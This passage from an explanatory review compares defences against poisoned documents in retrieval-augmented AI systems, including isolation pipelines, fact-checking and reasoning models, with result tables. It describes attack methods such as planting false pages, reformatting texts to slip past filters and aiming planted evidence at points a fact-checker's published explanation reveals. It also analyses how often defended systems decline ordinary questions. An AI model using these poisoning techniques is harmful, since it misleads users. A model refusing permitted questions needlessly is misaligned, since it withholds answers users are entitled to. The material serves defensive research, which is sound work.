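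Patil's system avoids the problem with wording by comparing the numbers themselves. But it works only where the facts are numbers in a predictable format, and it relies on 120 hand-written patterns for government terms.

### Measuring influence

The influence factor may be a bigger problem than support. The risk can't exceed the influence, because 1 minus support is never more than 1. The Auditor therefore certifies any record with an influence of 0.45 or less, even if every other document contradicts it.

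An embedding may barely change when a number changes. Patil compared 174 pairs of government-style passages in which he had altered a figure. The average cosine similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another, and large changes moved the embedding no more than small ones. Yu and colleagues don't say exactly how they turn similarity into influence. If influence is 1 minus the similarity, switching a full-sentence answer from "2 years" to "10 years" would probably score far below 0.45. The embedding should change more for very short answers, where the number makes up more of the text.

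Influence also depends on the content of the other records. If the system would have answered "2 years" anyway, removing the planted record changes nothing, so its influence is low and the Auditor certifies it. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a related problem with its own defence, which also tests the effect of removing one document. When several poisoned documents reinforce each other, the answer stays wrong whichever one is removed, so the test loses its signal.

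Removing records one at a time also takes a lot of computation. With three records, the system needs four answers, one using all of them and one after each removal. Yet Yu and colleagues count only three to four model calls per question for the entire pipeline. Their published Auditor prompt has the model estimate support, look for signs of planting and label each record as high risk, uncertain or low risk, but it doesn't mention influence. The formula may therefore describe what the Auditor is supposed to approximate, and the experiments can't show how well the formula itself works.

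The same prompt has a slot for "clean reference claims", but Yu and colleagues don't explain what went into it. They say elsewhere that the defence has no access to labels showing which documents are genuine, or to any outside knowledge base. If the slot held records from documents known to be clean, the Auditor had information that a real system wouldn't have.

### The main experiment

The planted texts came from *Confundo*, an attack by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026). A working RAG system cuts documents into chunks, which can split a planted text, and users rarely type the exact question an attacker expected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues trained a language model to write texts that remain effective under both conditions, and report up to 1.68 times the success of earlier attacks at producing wrong factual answers. Confundo can also slant opinions and induce made-up answers, but Yu and colleagues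 tested only the attack on factual answers.

The researchers used about 50 questions from each of five public question sets: SciFact, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO and FiQA, which covers finance. The Contriever retriever supplied ten passages per question, and the researchers put the poisoned document at a random place among them. The test therefore assumes the attacker has already got past retrieval. DeepSeek-Chat filled all four roles and judged the answers.

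RobustRAG was the best of the four rival defences. It divides the passages into groups, answers from each group separately and combines the answers. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the pipeline, which are the ranges of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the results from samples of this size.

| Question set | Undefended | RobustRAG | Cordon-MAS | Attacks that succeeded against Cordon-MAS | 95% interval |
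|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 62.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 1 of 50 | 0.1–10.7% |
| FiQA | 18.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2 of 50 | 0.5–13.7% |
| Natural Questions | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0 of 49 | 0.0–7.3% |
| MS MARCO | 20.9% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 2 of 43 | 0.6–15.8% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0 of 49 | 0.0–7.3% |
| Mean (count and interval pooled) | 27.5% | 14.3% | 2.1% | 5 of 241 | 0.8–4.8% |

A debate among several models averaged 16.8%. TrustRAG, which scores the trustworthiness of documents, averaged 26.0%, and rewording the question was useless at 28.2%.

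The improvement over the undefended system is far too large to be chance. The lead over RobustRAG depends heavily on SciFact. RobustRAG's percentages convert to 35 successful attacks, compared with 5 for the pipeline, and 21 of the 30 extra successes are on SciFact. On the other four sets together, the attack success rate is 6.8% for RobustRAG and 2.1% for the pipeline. On Natural Questions, the two systems differ by one question.

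Refusals also count as failed attacks. The Gate blocked 67% of poisoned questions on average, whereas RobustRAG answered every question in the clean test.

### Three models

Yu and colleagues repeated the test on SciFact and Natural Questions with two other models, using 50 questions from each set.

| Model | SciFact, undefended | SciFact, Cordon-MAS | Natural Questions, undefended | Natural Questions, Cordon-MAS |
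|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 4% | 38% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 43% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38% | 0% | 6% | 4% |

They conclude that the protection comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on the model. The SciFact columns support this. On Natural Questions, only GPT-4o shows a clear benefit, because the attack hardly worked on the other two models even without the defence. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do in these roles.

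In every run, the same model filled all four roles. If that model tends to treat a certain kind of false claim as plausible, the Extractor and the Auditor may share that tendency. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using different models for the roles, but they haven't tried it. They also used only one retriever.

### Results that move with the seed

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so here it affects which questions the researchers draw. The main results use seed 42. Yu and colleagues also drew a larger sample with seed 100, and the same pipeline's attack success rate on SciFact was 46.9% in that sample, compared with 2.0% in the main results.

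A strengthened Auditor brought this down to 26.5% (26 of 98 questions, 95% interval 18.8% to 36.0%). It also asks the model whether each claim fits established knowledge, and assigns a risk of at least 0.7 to any claim that seems very implausible, however many documents support it. The undefended rate in this sample was 65.3%, so the pipeline prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the larger sample on Natural Questions, the rate was 4.0% with the original Auditor and 8.1% undefended, and the intervals overlap.

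Yu and colleagues think the SciFact figure rose from 2.0% to 26.5% in the larger sample because its questions drew in more poisoned documents, which also agreed with one another more often. Deliberate collusion exploits the same weakness. The researchers consider the larger sample more reliable, but their main results, including the headline mean of 2.1%, use the 2.0% figure because they ran most of the rival defences only on the smaller samples.

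In one breakdown, the Auditor rejected all 40 false records that the Extractor had produced from SciFact, but in the larger sample, the original Auditor certified nearly all the false records.

Some of the other numbers conflict even when the seed is the same. The component tests include runs of the complete pipeline, with attack success rates that differ from the main results:

| Question set | Seed 42, main results | Seed 42, component tests | Seed 123, main results | Seed 123, component tests |
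|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 2.0% | 2% | 0.0% | 4% |
| FiQA | 4.0% | 8% | 0.0% | 10% |
| Natural Questions | 0.0% | 4% | 2.0% | 6% |
| MS MARCO | 4.7% | 4% | 2.3% | 6% |
| HotpotQA | 0.0% | 6% | 0.0% | 8% |
| Mean | 2.1% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 6.8% |

Even 6.8% is far below the undefended rates in the main results, which averaged 27.5% with seed 42 and 22.2% with seed 123. The results seem to support a large reduction on these samples but not its exact size, so the difference between, say, 2% and 6% is not very meaningful.

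The number of planted documents is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues describe the standard attack as one poisoned document per question, yet they count 238 retrieved poisoned documents for the 50 SciFact questions, or nearly five per question. For MS MARCO the count is 42, or about one per question. In a separate test that retrieved 20 passages, an average of 9.6 were poisoned. If the main experiment did contain extra poisoned documents, the pipeline withstood a stronger attack than the one described, but its results are a poor guide to how it handles a single poisoned document.

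The model's judging is less of a worry. Three people graded 100 answers without seeing the model's verdicts, and Yu and colleagues report that the majority agreed with the model on 98. They write that in the other two, the model counted an attack as successful and the majority did not. Their table of the same data shows only one disagreement, in which the majority counted an attack as successful and the model did not. Neither version would change the attack success rates much.

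### Related systems since May 2026

No other group appears to have published a replication of Cordon-MAS as of early October 2026. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, discuss it at some length and credit its structure with blocking attacks that need the final model to read persuasive raw text. Their own defence filters and re-ranks documents but lets the raw text through, and takes a vote among three models. They note that neither system has been tested against the other's attacks.

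Mohanty and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about defences that only their designers have attacked. TriShieldRAG reduced the attack success rate of the ordinary PoisonedRAG texts from 79% to 1%. When Mohanty and colleagues changed only the formatting of the planted documents, every one got past the filter and the rate rose to 62%, compared with 56% for the undefended system. Yu and colleagues tried attacks aimed at their own Auditor and Gate, but nobody outside the team seems to have done so.

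*DenialRAG* (2026), a newer attack that needs only one planted document, would be a natural test of an extract-then-decide pipeline. Its evaluation covers five defences, including RobustRAG and TrustRAG, but none of this kind.

*Socrates-RAG* (2026) addresses true claims that have only one source. When the retrieved evidence conflicts, the system runs a small number of extra searches for independent evidence that could resolve the conflict, and declines to answer if it finds none. For the extended pump warranty, it might look for the manufacturer's current terms before rejecting the only page that reports the extension.

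## The case that false statements need checking, not isolation

Cordon-MAS judges a claim only against the other passages that the search returned. Schlichtkrull wants the system to look beyond those passages. In *Attacks by Content*, a position paper from October 2025, he argues that an attacker doesn't need to give a model instructions if a false statement will achieve the same goal.

He overstates the novelty of such attacks when he calls them previously unstudied, since Zou and colleagues had planted false statements more than a year earlier. But his category is wider than theirs because it includes omission, bias and bad arguments. For example, a web page could truthfully state that the pump has a 10-year warranty but omit that the warranty covers only the casing.

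Defences that look for commands find nothing in a page that misleads only through false statements. Schlichtkrull points out that CaMeL's designers place attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" outside the scope of defences against injected instructions.

An extract-then-decide pipeline has the same weakness. The false "10 years" record for the pump is well formed and matches its source, so checking the extractor's work doesn't reveal the error.

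The system needs evidence from outside the page, because a closer reading wouldn't settle whether the page is true. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at spotting lies from the wording alone, and language models can imitate the style of honest text. The system also can't simply resist persuasion by documents, since the purpose of retrieval is to learn from them.

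### Planted pages in live search products

This already happens outside the laboratory. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, published in February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then told users that he was very good at it.

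Google told the BBC that its ranking systems keep search results "99% spam-free" and that it was working to address attempts to game them. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt covert efforts to influence its tools. *AI-чатботи легко обманути* ("AI chatbots are easy to fool"), an article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, reports that Google has since changed its spam rules to forbid manipulating AI answers. It also reports that researchers still planted other invented facts after the change.

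Germain probably benefited from choosing a subject nobody else had written about. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes a test in which researchers posted about a concept they had invented, on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried didn't catch on. An invented concept has no independent pages about it, so a search can return only the planted ones, and comparing the retrieved passages with one another is useless.

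Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, gives a more serious example. He and his colleagues at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, were about to publish a story on a Texas oil refinery start-up when they looked up another company its chief executive had incorporated. The company was real, but its fictional website and Google's unreliable AI answers briefly convinced Elliott that he had missed a major business. The phone numbers listed for this supposed multinational also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and an OB-GYN office. A person can discover this by investigating the source, but a decider cannot if it receives only the company's name, its line of business and a link.

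### Five steps borrowed from fact-checkers

Schlichtkrull proposes that the system adopt some of the practices of professional fact-checkers. Researchers have worked on automated fact-checking for over a decade, and he argues that developers should reuse their methods to protect assistants. His remedy has five steps, applied here to the pump.

1. **Choose which claims to check.** Searching costs time and money, so the system saves it for claims that could do harm if false or that it has reason to doubt. The length of a warranty may decide a purchase. The colour of the pump probably won't.
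2. **Retrieve evidence.** The system searches for material that supports or refutes the claim. False claims tend to recur, so Schlichtkrull recommends starting with databases of published fact-checks. No fact-checker is likely to have written about a pump, so here the system would look for the manufacturer's current terms.
3. **Judge the sources.** The system finds out who runs the public website and whether it has been reliable. In earlier work, Schlichtkrull showed that a second round of retrieval can gather this kind of background automatically, so that the system need not go by how trustworthy a site looks.
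4. **Judge the truth of the claim.** A model weighs the evidence. It needs a fixed rule for cases where it finds nothing, or where the evidence conflicts.
5. **Report the reasoning.** The assistant tells the user which source it believed and why. People tend to rely too much on such systems, and Schlichtkrull cites a study in which explanations reduced this, provided they were easy to understand.

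None of the steps in this list requires the decider to read raw passages. Fact records could serve as the claims to check, as long as each record keeps its provenance for the third step. Schlichtkrull's dispute with Yu and colleagues is therefore mostly about whether isolation is enough, and a developer could build both isolation and checking. Checking requires more searches and more model calls for each question. Schlichtkrull acknowledges this and notes that journalists often give cost as a reason for not using automated fact-checking tools.

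### Sixty attacks on 19 models

To test whether checking helps, Schlichtkrull drafted 60 scenarios with Claude Opus 4 and edited them by hand. There are ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a model acting as a research assistant has a task from a user and finds a document containing the attack, such as an advertisement for an investment scheme with implausibly steady returns. The model must decide, yes or no, whether to pass the information on to the user.

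Every model received each scenario in four versions: the document alone, the document with a sentence refuting it (the fact-check), the document with a critical assessment of its source (the source warning), and the document with both. The table shows the share of attacks that each model passed on.

| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
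| o4-mini (high) | 85.0% | 58.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean of all 19 models | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

Without protection, even the most resistant model passed along more than half of the attacks. The source warning, which covers everything on the page, worked better for all 19 models than the fact-check, which refutes a single statement. The experiment doesn't show why, and the warnings may have been blunter, but the result is a reason to keep provenance in the fact records and show it to the decider.

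The success of an attack also depended on its subject. Fake charities got past every undefended model nearly every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 repeated none of the false healthcare claims. Schlichtkrull thinks charity fraud is especially dangerous because people want to give quickly after a disaster, before anyone has published reliable evidence about who is collecting the money. A search may therefore find the least evidence about the claims that most need checking.

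A general warning to be careful did much less than specific evidence. Schlichtkrull also ran Grok 3 with the instructions its developer uses in the live product, which include advice not to trust sources blindly. The share of attacks passed on fell from 91.7% to 65.0%. When he deleted only the advice, the share was 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the instructions.

The most important limitation is that Schlichtkrull knew which documents were false and supplied the warnings and correct refutations himself. The experiment therefore shows how models use a correct refutation, but doesn't test whether a system could find one. He reports that the best fact-checking systems reach the right verdict on 60% to 65% of real-world claims, a figure from 2024. As a rough illustration, suppose a system found both the refutation and the warning for 65% of the attacks on GPT-4.1 and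 nothing for the rest. The model would then pass on about 36% of attacks, compared with 6.7% in the table. A system that sometimes returned a mistaken fact-check could do worse.

All 60 documents were also attacks, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B may look like the best model in the table at using fact-checks only because it is the most inclined to answer "no". To tell the difference, Schlichtkrull would have needed to include honest documents, some with false refutations, which an attacker could plant as easily as a false warranty.

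He also observes that within several families the smaller models were less vulnerable, and suggests that larger models may not become better judges of sources. The evidence for this prediction is weak, because it comes from nineteen models from 2024 and 2025 that were asked a single yes/no question about each document.

### ReliableRAG: a credibility score for every record

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) applies part of this idea to extracted facts. It is designed for questions that need several facts in sequence, where one false link can make the answer wrong. The system turns each document into (subject, predicate, object) triples, which are equivalent to fact records. A second model then scores each triple's credibility from 0 to 10, checking whether the subject and object exist, then whether the stated relation between them is true. "Albert Einstein was the first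 recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics" scores 0 because the relation is false, even though both entities are real.

When a question arrives, the system ranks the triples by

reliability = α · relevance + (1 − α) · credibility

where relevance is the cosine similarity between the triple and the question, and α is 0.4. (Relevance can't exceed 1 and credibility goes up to 10. Jiang and colleagues don't mention rescaling either of them, and without it credibility would swamp relevance.)

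The system then builds chains of triples. A selector model receives the top-ranked triples as a multiple-choice list, plus an option to stop if the chain already answers the question. The system keeps several of the most probable choices, adds each to its own copy of the chain and searches again using the question and the chain so far. It scores each chain by multiplying the probabilities of its choices, and drops the lowest-scoring chains after each round. For a question about the birthplace of the pump's designer, a chain might start with a triple naming the designer and add one giving the designer's birthplace.

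One version gives the final model only the triples, as an extract-then-decide pipeline would. The other uses the chains to choose source documents and gives the model those documents in full.

Jiang and colleagues tested both on 1,000 questions from each of three question sets, with one planted document per question. The table shows the share of questions that got exactly the right answer when the final model was Llama 3 8B.

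| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, nothing planted | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary RAG | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Whole documents, low scorers removed | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, full documents | 32.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| ReliableRAG, triples only | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, triples only, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

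The last row comes from what Jiang and colleagues call the ideal setting, in which they scored every Wikipedia document 10 and every planted one 1. No real system would have those scores, so the row shows only how much a nearly perfect judge would help. When a model assigned the scores, the triples-only version still did best on all three datasets, although on HotpotQA it beat the much simpler method of discarding low-scoring documents by less than two points.

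The credibility scores contributed little to that result. When Jiang and colleagues removed the scoring module in a separate test, they got 37.8%, 30.1% and 17.2% on the three sets, almost the same as with realistic scores. They don't make this comparison themselves or fully explain what replaced the module, so it needs some caution, but it suggests that most of the gain over ordinary RAG came from the triples and the chains. A better judge would help, since in a stripped-down version without chains, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 29.5% without scores to 34.4% with scores from GLM-4-Flash, the model used in the main tests, and to 41.3% with scores from the larger Qwen3.5-35B.

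GLM-4-Flash was worse at judging single facts than whole documents. Jiang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.86 for documents and 0.67 for single facts, stored as triples. AUC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen genuine item scores higher than a randomly chosen planted one, so guessing would give 0.5. The figure for triples somewhat understates the model's ability, because a planted document also contains true statements, and the measure counts a high score for one of those as a mistake. Even so, splitting a document into separate facts presumably removes context that helps to expose it.

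The larger problem is that ReliableRAG prompts the scoring model to base its scores on internal knowledge, so it doesn't search for outside evidence and skips Schlichtkrull's second and third steps. That knowledge may well include who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but it is unlikely to include the warranty on a particular pump. If the manufacturer changed the terms last week, the model might rate the old figure as more credible than the new one.

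The full-document and triples-only versions performed similarly with ideal scores, but with realistic scores the triples-only version gave more right answers in all nine combinations of question set and final model. When the judge makes mistakes, returning the planted document's full text to the final model appears to do extra damage, so isolation and checking may work better together than either does alone.

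### Socrates-RAG: two searches, then an answer or none

*Socrates-RAG* (September 2026) searches for evidence. One model plays several roles in turn. It lists the competing answers and the facts each depends on, picks one unsettled fact that would separate them, and writes a search query for it. After reading the results, it may write one more query. It then decides whether the evidence settles the question, and either answers with citations or declines to answer.

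Ordinary code limits the system to two queries with three documents each. It also blocks any answer unless the cited pages include either an official record that directly connects the answer to the question's subject or two linked records that do so together.

The choice of query matters because an attacker can plant many copies of the same claim. Searching again for "pump warranty length" would mostly return more copies. If the manufacturer's terms score higher than every copy for some other query, then no number of copies can push them out of the top three. If three copies score higher, the terms disappear from view. The developers express the benefit of better queries as

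gain in correct answers = α · (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method of searching finds the decisive evidence, and α is the chance of a correct answer once it has been found. The formula assumes that both methods decline when they don't find it.

The developers invented 48 test cases about fictional people and archives so that the model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) couldn't know the answers from its training. Each case opened with several coordinated pages giving the same false answer, but a good search could find an official record with the true one. The control was the same model writing ordinary queries with the same search budget. RobustRAG and TrustRAG worked only from the opening pages.

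| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 45 | 0 | 3 |
| Same model, ordinary queries | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| TrustRAG, no further search | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| RobustRAG, no further search | 0 | 48 | 0 |

The developers designed the cases so that the opening pages never contained the truth, so RobustRAG and TrustRAG could not answer correctly. The comparison still shows how badly a defence can fail when it has to choose among pages that are all wrong. Searching at all made the biggest difference, and ordinary queries already solved 38 cases.

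Socrates-RAG's way of choosing queries solved seven more cases than ordinary queries did, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. All seven came from the 24 cases in which the system needed one record to find the next, where Socrates-RAG solved 21 and ordinary queries solved 14. Both methods solved every case in which one record was enough. Socrates-RAG also wrote about 84% more text and took 60% longer.

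These numbers depend on the decisive record existing and a good query finding it, and the developers make no claim about how often the open web would meet those conditions. The planted pages were not designed to mislead this particular system, and the developers acknowledge that they haven't tested attacks that are. The rule for releasing an answer is based only on the text of the pages, so an attacker might satisfy it by forging an official record.

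### Poisoning the checker

A checker also retrieves documents, so an attacker can plant documents for it to find. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attacked two of the strongest automated fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact. InFact won a public fact-checking competition in 2024. Both systems break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the results into a verdict.

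Breaking a claim into parts gives some protection by itself, because the system searches for the details and may never retrieve texts planted about the whole claim. Fact2Fiction gets around this by predicting the smaller questions and planting false evidence on each, so that the pieces support one another. The attacker also submits the claim beforehand, reads the explanation the checker publishes with its verdict, and concentrates the planted texts on the points that mattered most.

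He and colleagues used real claims that professional fact-checkers had judged, each with a pool of about 823 texts from the web. They kept only the claims that each system got right before the attack, which left 265 to 274 per system. An attack succeeded if it reversed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or vice versa. For comparison, they also ran the PoisonedRAG attack and included a simple checker that searches once for the entire claim. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker adds about eight texts to a claim's pool, and at 8% about 66.

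| Checker | PoisonedRAG, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

The two advanced checkers were clearly harder to fool than the simple one against PoisonedRAG, but they had no advantage left against Fact2Fiction with eight texts. At the 1% rate, only about a quarter of the evidence InFact retrieved was planted, yet the attack spoiled 65.3% of its correct verdicts, including those that changed to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

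Some verdicts would probably have changed on a second run anyway, because He and colleagues ran the models with randomness switched on. The attacker and the checkers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. He and colleagues report that the attack still worked with Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are not much newer.

Published explanations pose a problem for Schlichtkrull's fifth step because an explanation that helps the user judge the answer also helps an attacker choose where to lie, at least when the attacker can plant only a few texts. When He and colleagues spread the planted texts evenly instead of concentrating them where the explanation pointed, attack success at the 1% rate fell from 42.4% to 34.6% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% on InFact. At the 8% rate, the advantage from concentrating the texts shrank to three points on InFact.

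He and colleagues conclude that existing defences are ineffective, which is too harsh on one of them. Planted texts tend to resemble one another, and a filter that removed suspiciously similar groups of texts lowered the attack's success at the 1% rate to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact. Even so, a checker that reverses a quarter of its correct verdicts is a poor safeguard. Rewording the claim barely helped, with success at 39.4% on both systems, and the planted texts read too naturally for a filter that looks for odd phrasing to catch them.

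The same weakness can appear without an attacker. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes how Perplexity, an AI search tool, reported a September 2025 change to Google's ranking system that never happened. Both sources it cited were AI-written articles on marketing agencies' blogs. The story had also spread to several other sites, so a checker that looked for another page to confirm it would have found one.

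Nobody seems to have published a defence designed specifically against Fact2Fiction, but Schlichtkrull had already listed the poisoning of a checker's evidence among the limits of his proposal, and he advises care with assistants that can make payments. The best reply on his behalf is probably that He and colleagues tested little of his third step. By their description, neither DEFAME nor InFact separately investigates who published each piece of evidence. An attacker who can add eight texts to a pool from the open web may be unable to alter a fact-checking organisation's database or a manufacturer's own website. Checking the pump's warranty on the manufacturer's website would defeat the planted page, if the system knows which website really belongs to the manufacturer.

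## The case for letting a reasoning model read the documents

Isolation and outside checks both assume that a model can't safely read a planted document on its own. Ghassabi disagrees in *Only Agents Capable of System 2 Thinking may Access Untrusted Documents*, released in August 2026. "System 2" is a term for slow, deliberate thought, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Ghassabi argues that strict isolation has serious drawbacks, and that models which deliberate before answering resist corrupted evidence well enough to read it directly. The title sounds like a reply to the Cordon Principle of Yu and colleagues, who would keep the documents away from whichever model writes the answer.

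Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Given the three pump passages in full, such a model could notice that the page offering 10 years appeals to "current terms" without giving a date, and that the manual comes from the manufacturer. A table of fact records keeps the source but loses the wording. Jiang and colleagues' result also suggests that the full text helps, since their scoring model was better at telling planted from genuine text when it judged whole documents than when it judged single facts.

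### What isolation costs

The best figures on how much time and money a pipeline adds come from Yu and colleagues, who argue for using one. They report that their pipeline makes three to four model calls per question, takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much. These multiples are hard to check because Yu and colleagues publish no timings for ordinary RAG. Their runs of 50 clean questions took between 32 and 48 minutes, or roughly 40 to 60 seconds a question if the questions ran one after another. Removing the Gate more than halved the running time on poisoned questions, but in the component tests it raised the attack success rate from about 6% to 29%.

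A reasoning model also takes time and money to run, and an attacker can increase both. *CODE* (2026) describes poisoned passages whose contradictions with one another make reasoning models reason for far longer than they need to. The final answers are no less accurate, so an operator who watched only for wrong answers would miss the attack.

The bigger drawback of isolation is that it leaves many questions unanswered. With no poisoned documents present, the pipeline answered 79% of questions on MS MARCO, 74% on SciFact, 58% on FiQA, 50% on Natural Questions and 40% on HotpotQA, an average of 60%. Ordinary RAG answered every question. The pipeline answered the fewest on HotpotQA because its later components can't connect facts extracted separately from different documents, as a model that reads all the passages together can.

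They also graded the answers on three of the five sets. Multiplying the answer rate by the grades gives the outcome for every 100 clean questions:

| Question set | System | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Cordon-MAS | 64 | 7 | 3 | 26 |
| SciFact | Ordinary RAG | 46 | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | Cordon-MAS | 39 | 8 | 3 | 50 |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 66 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
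| MS MARCO | Cordon-MAS | 64 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| MS MARCO | Ordinary RAG | 67 | 21 | 12 | 0 |

How many right answers isolation loses depends heavily on the questions. On SciFact, the pipeline gives more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. On MS MARCO, it loses three right answers and avoids eight wrong ones. On Natural Questions, it loses 27 right answers and avoids 11 wrong ones, which is a large loss when nobody is attacking.

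These products are approximate. Half of the 50 questions would be 25 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 25 equals the 78% reported for Natural Questions. The grades may come from a different sample than the answer rates.

Yu and colleagues summarise the trade-off differently. They say the pipeline answers 49% of questions correctly, while ordinary RAG answers 53% correctly and gets the other 47% wrong with no sign of uncertainty. This comparison is unreliable. In their own grading, ordinary RAG is right 60% of the time on average, and outright wrong answers range from 12% to 30%, with the remainder partly right. They calculated the 49% by multiplying an answer rate averaged over five sets by a correctness figure averaged over three.

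They also argue that the 40% of clean questions the pipeline declines is a loss "revealed by the defense, not created by it", because the evidence was always too thin and ordinary RAG hid this. That can't fully explain the results on Natural Questions, where ordinary RAG got 66 of every 100 questions right and the pipeline answered only 50. The pipeline must have declined at least 16 of the 66 that ordinary RAG answered correctly.

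Still, much of the lost performance seems to come from the prompts rather than from isolation itself. The pipeline at first answered only 14% of clean SciFact questions. Telling the Extractor what the user had asked raised this to 32%, because it stopped sending the Auditor so many irrelevant claims. A more lenient Gate raised it to 58%, and telling the Synthesizer to trust the Gate raised it to 74%, all without adding or removing a component. Further rewording might recover more, but a more lenient Gate is also easier to get past, and Yu and colleagues don't report attack success rates from before the changes. In Highlight and Summarize, another design that divides the work between two models, the split did not lower answer quality.

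### When declining is better than answering

The isolation side replies that a refusal is never wrong, whereas a false answer looks just like a true one. How much weight this carries depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, and ignore partly right answers. The split pipeline then comes out ahead on clean questions when

c > (right answers lost) / (wrong answers avoided)

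On Natural Questions the threshold is 27/11, so a wrong answer has to do about two and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. On MS MARCO it is 3/8. Attacks lower both thresholds because they add wrong answers mainly to the undefended system.

For a question about drug doses, or a payment that software will send without human review, c is far above 2.5 and declining is the better policy. Declining is also more acceptable when the user has another source, as a pharmacist does in the official leaflet. But a shop whose assistant declines half of its customers' questions about pumps will probably switch it off or go back to the ordinary one. Yu and colleagues concede that refusals are a problem where coverage is critical.

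A defence also needs to refuse poisoned questions rather than clean ones. In the same tests, TrustRAG refused 46% of clean SciFact questions but only 6% of poisoned ones. The split pipeline did much better on that set, refusing 26% of the clean questions and 86% of the poisoned ones.

The last pair of figures also shows that a planted document raised the share of SciFact questions left unanswered from about a quarter to more than four fifths. An attacker who only wants to stop a rival's assistant from confirming its warranty has therefore largely succeeded. The attack success rate still counts this as a win for the defence, because the assistant did not tell customers that the warranty lasts 10 years.

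### A warning in the prompt is not deliberation

Most published tests of models reading bad evidence mainly show what doesn't work. They used models that answer without reasoning first, so they are only indirectly relevant to Ghassabi's proposal.

The simplest substitute for deliberation is to tell the model to be careful. Yu and colleagues' contradiction prompt helped somewhat, but a prompt urging caution about unreliable evidence made matters worse in *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026). Dahal and Xiong took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, planted one poisoned passage per question and compared answers with and without each defence. With the cautious prompt, endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The main model was Llama 3 8B, which is small and not trained to reason at length. It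 isn't clear why the warning backfired.

Safeguards that rely on instructions can also be sensitive to wording. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), researchers told agents to check their records for faked claims of authority before acting, in a setting where one possible action was deleting all the files. Two wordings of the instruction gave very different outcomes, which makes this safeguard hard to rely on.

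Dahal and Xiong also tested a more structured procedure, an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters the passages and then has the model resolve conflicts. It lowered endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 11% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 7% on Natural Questions. The model still reads raw text, so this result gives some support to Ghassabi's side, although the filter may account for part of the drop. TrustRAG barely helped in Yu and colleagues' tests, which used other attacks and another model.

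An automatic count like Zou and colleagues' did not show the size of that improvement. On HotpotQA, the count was 60 out of 100 with or without TrustRAG. TrustRAG appeared to cause 20 new failures, but the researchers read those answers and found that 14 mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it. This kind of scoring is particularly unfair to a system that discusses its evidence, as a reasoning model would. The better measure also has gaps, because the judging model gave no clear verdict on 9 of the undefended answers and 10 of TrustRAG's.

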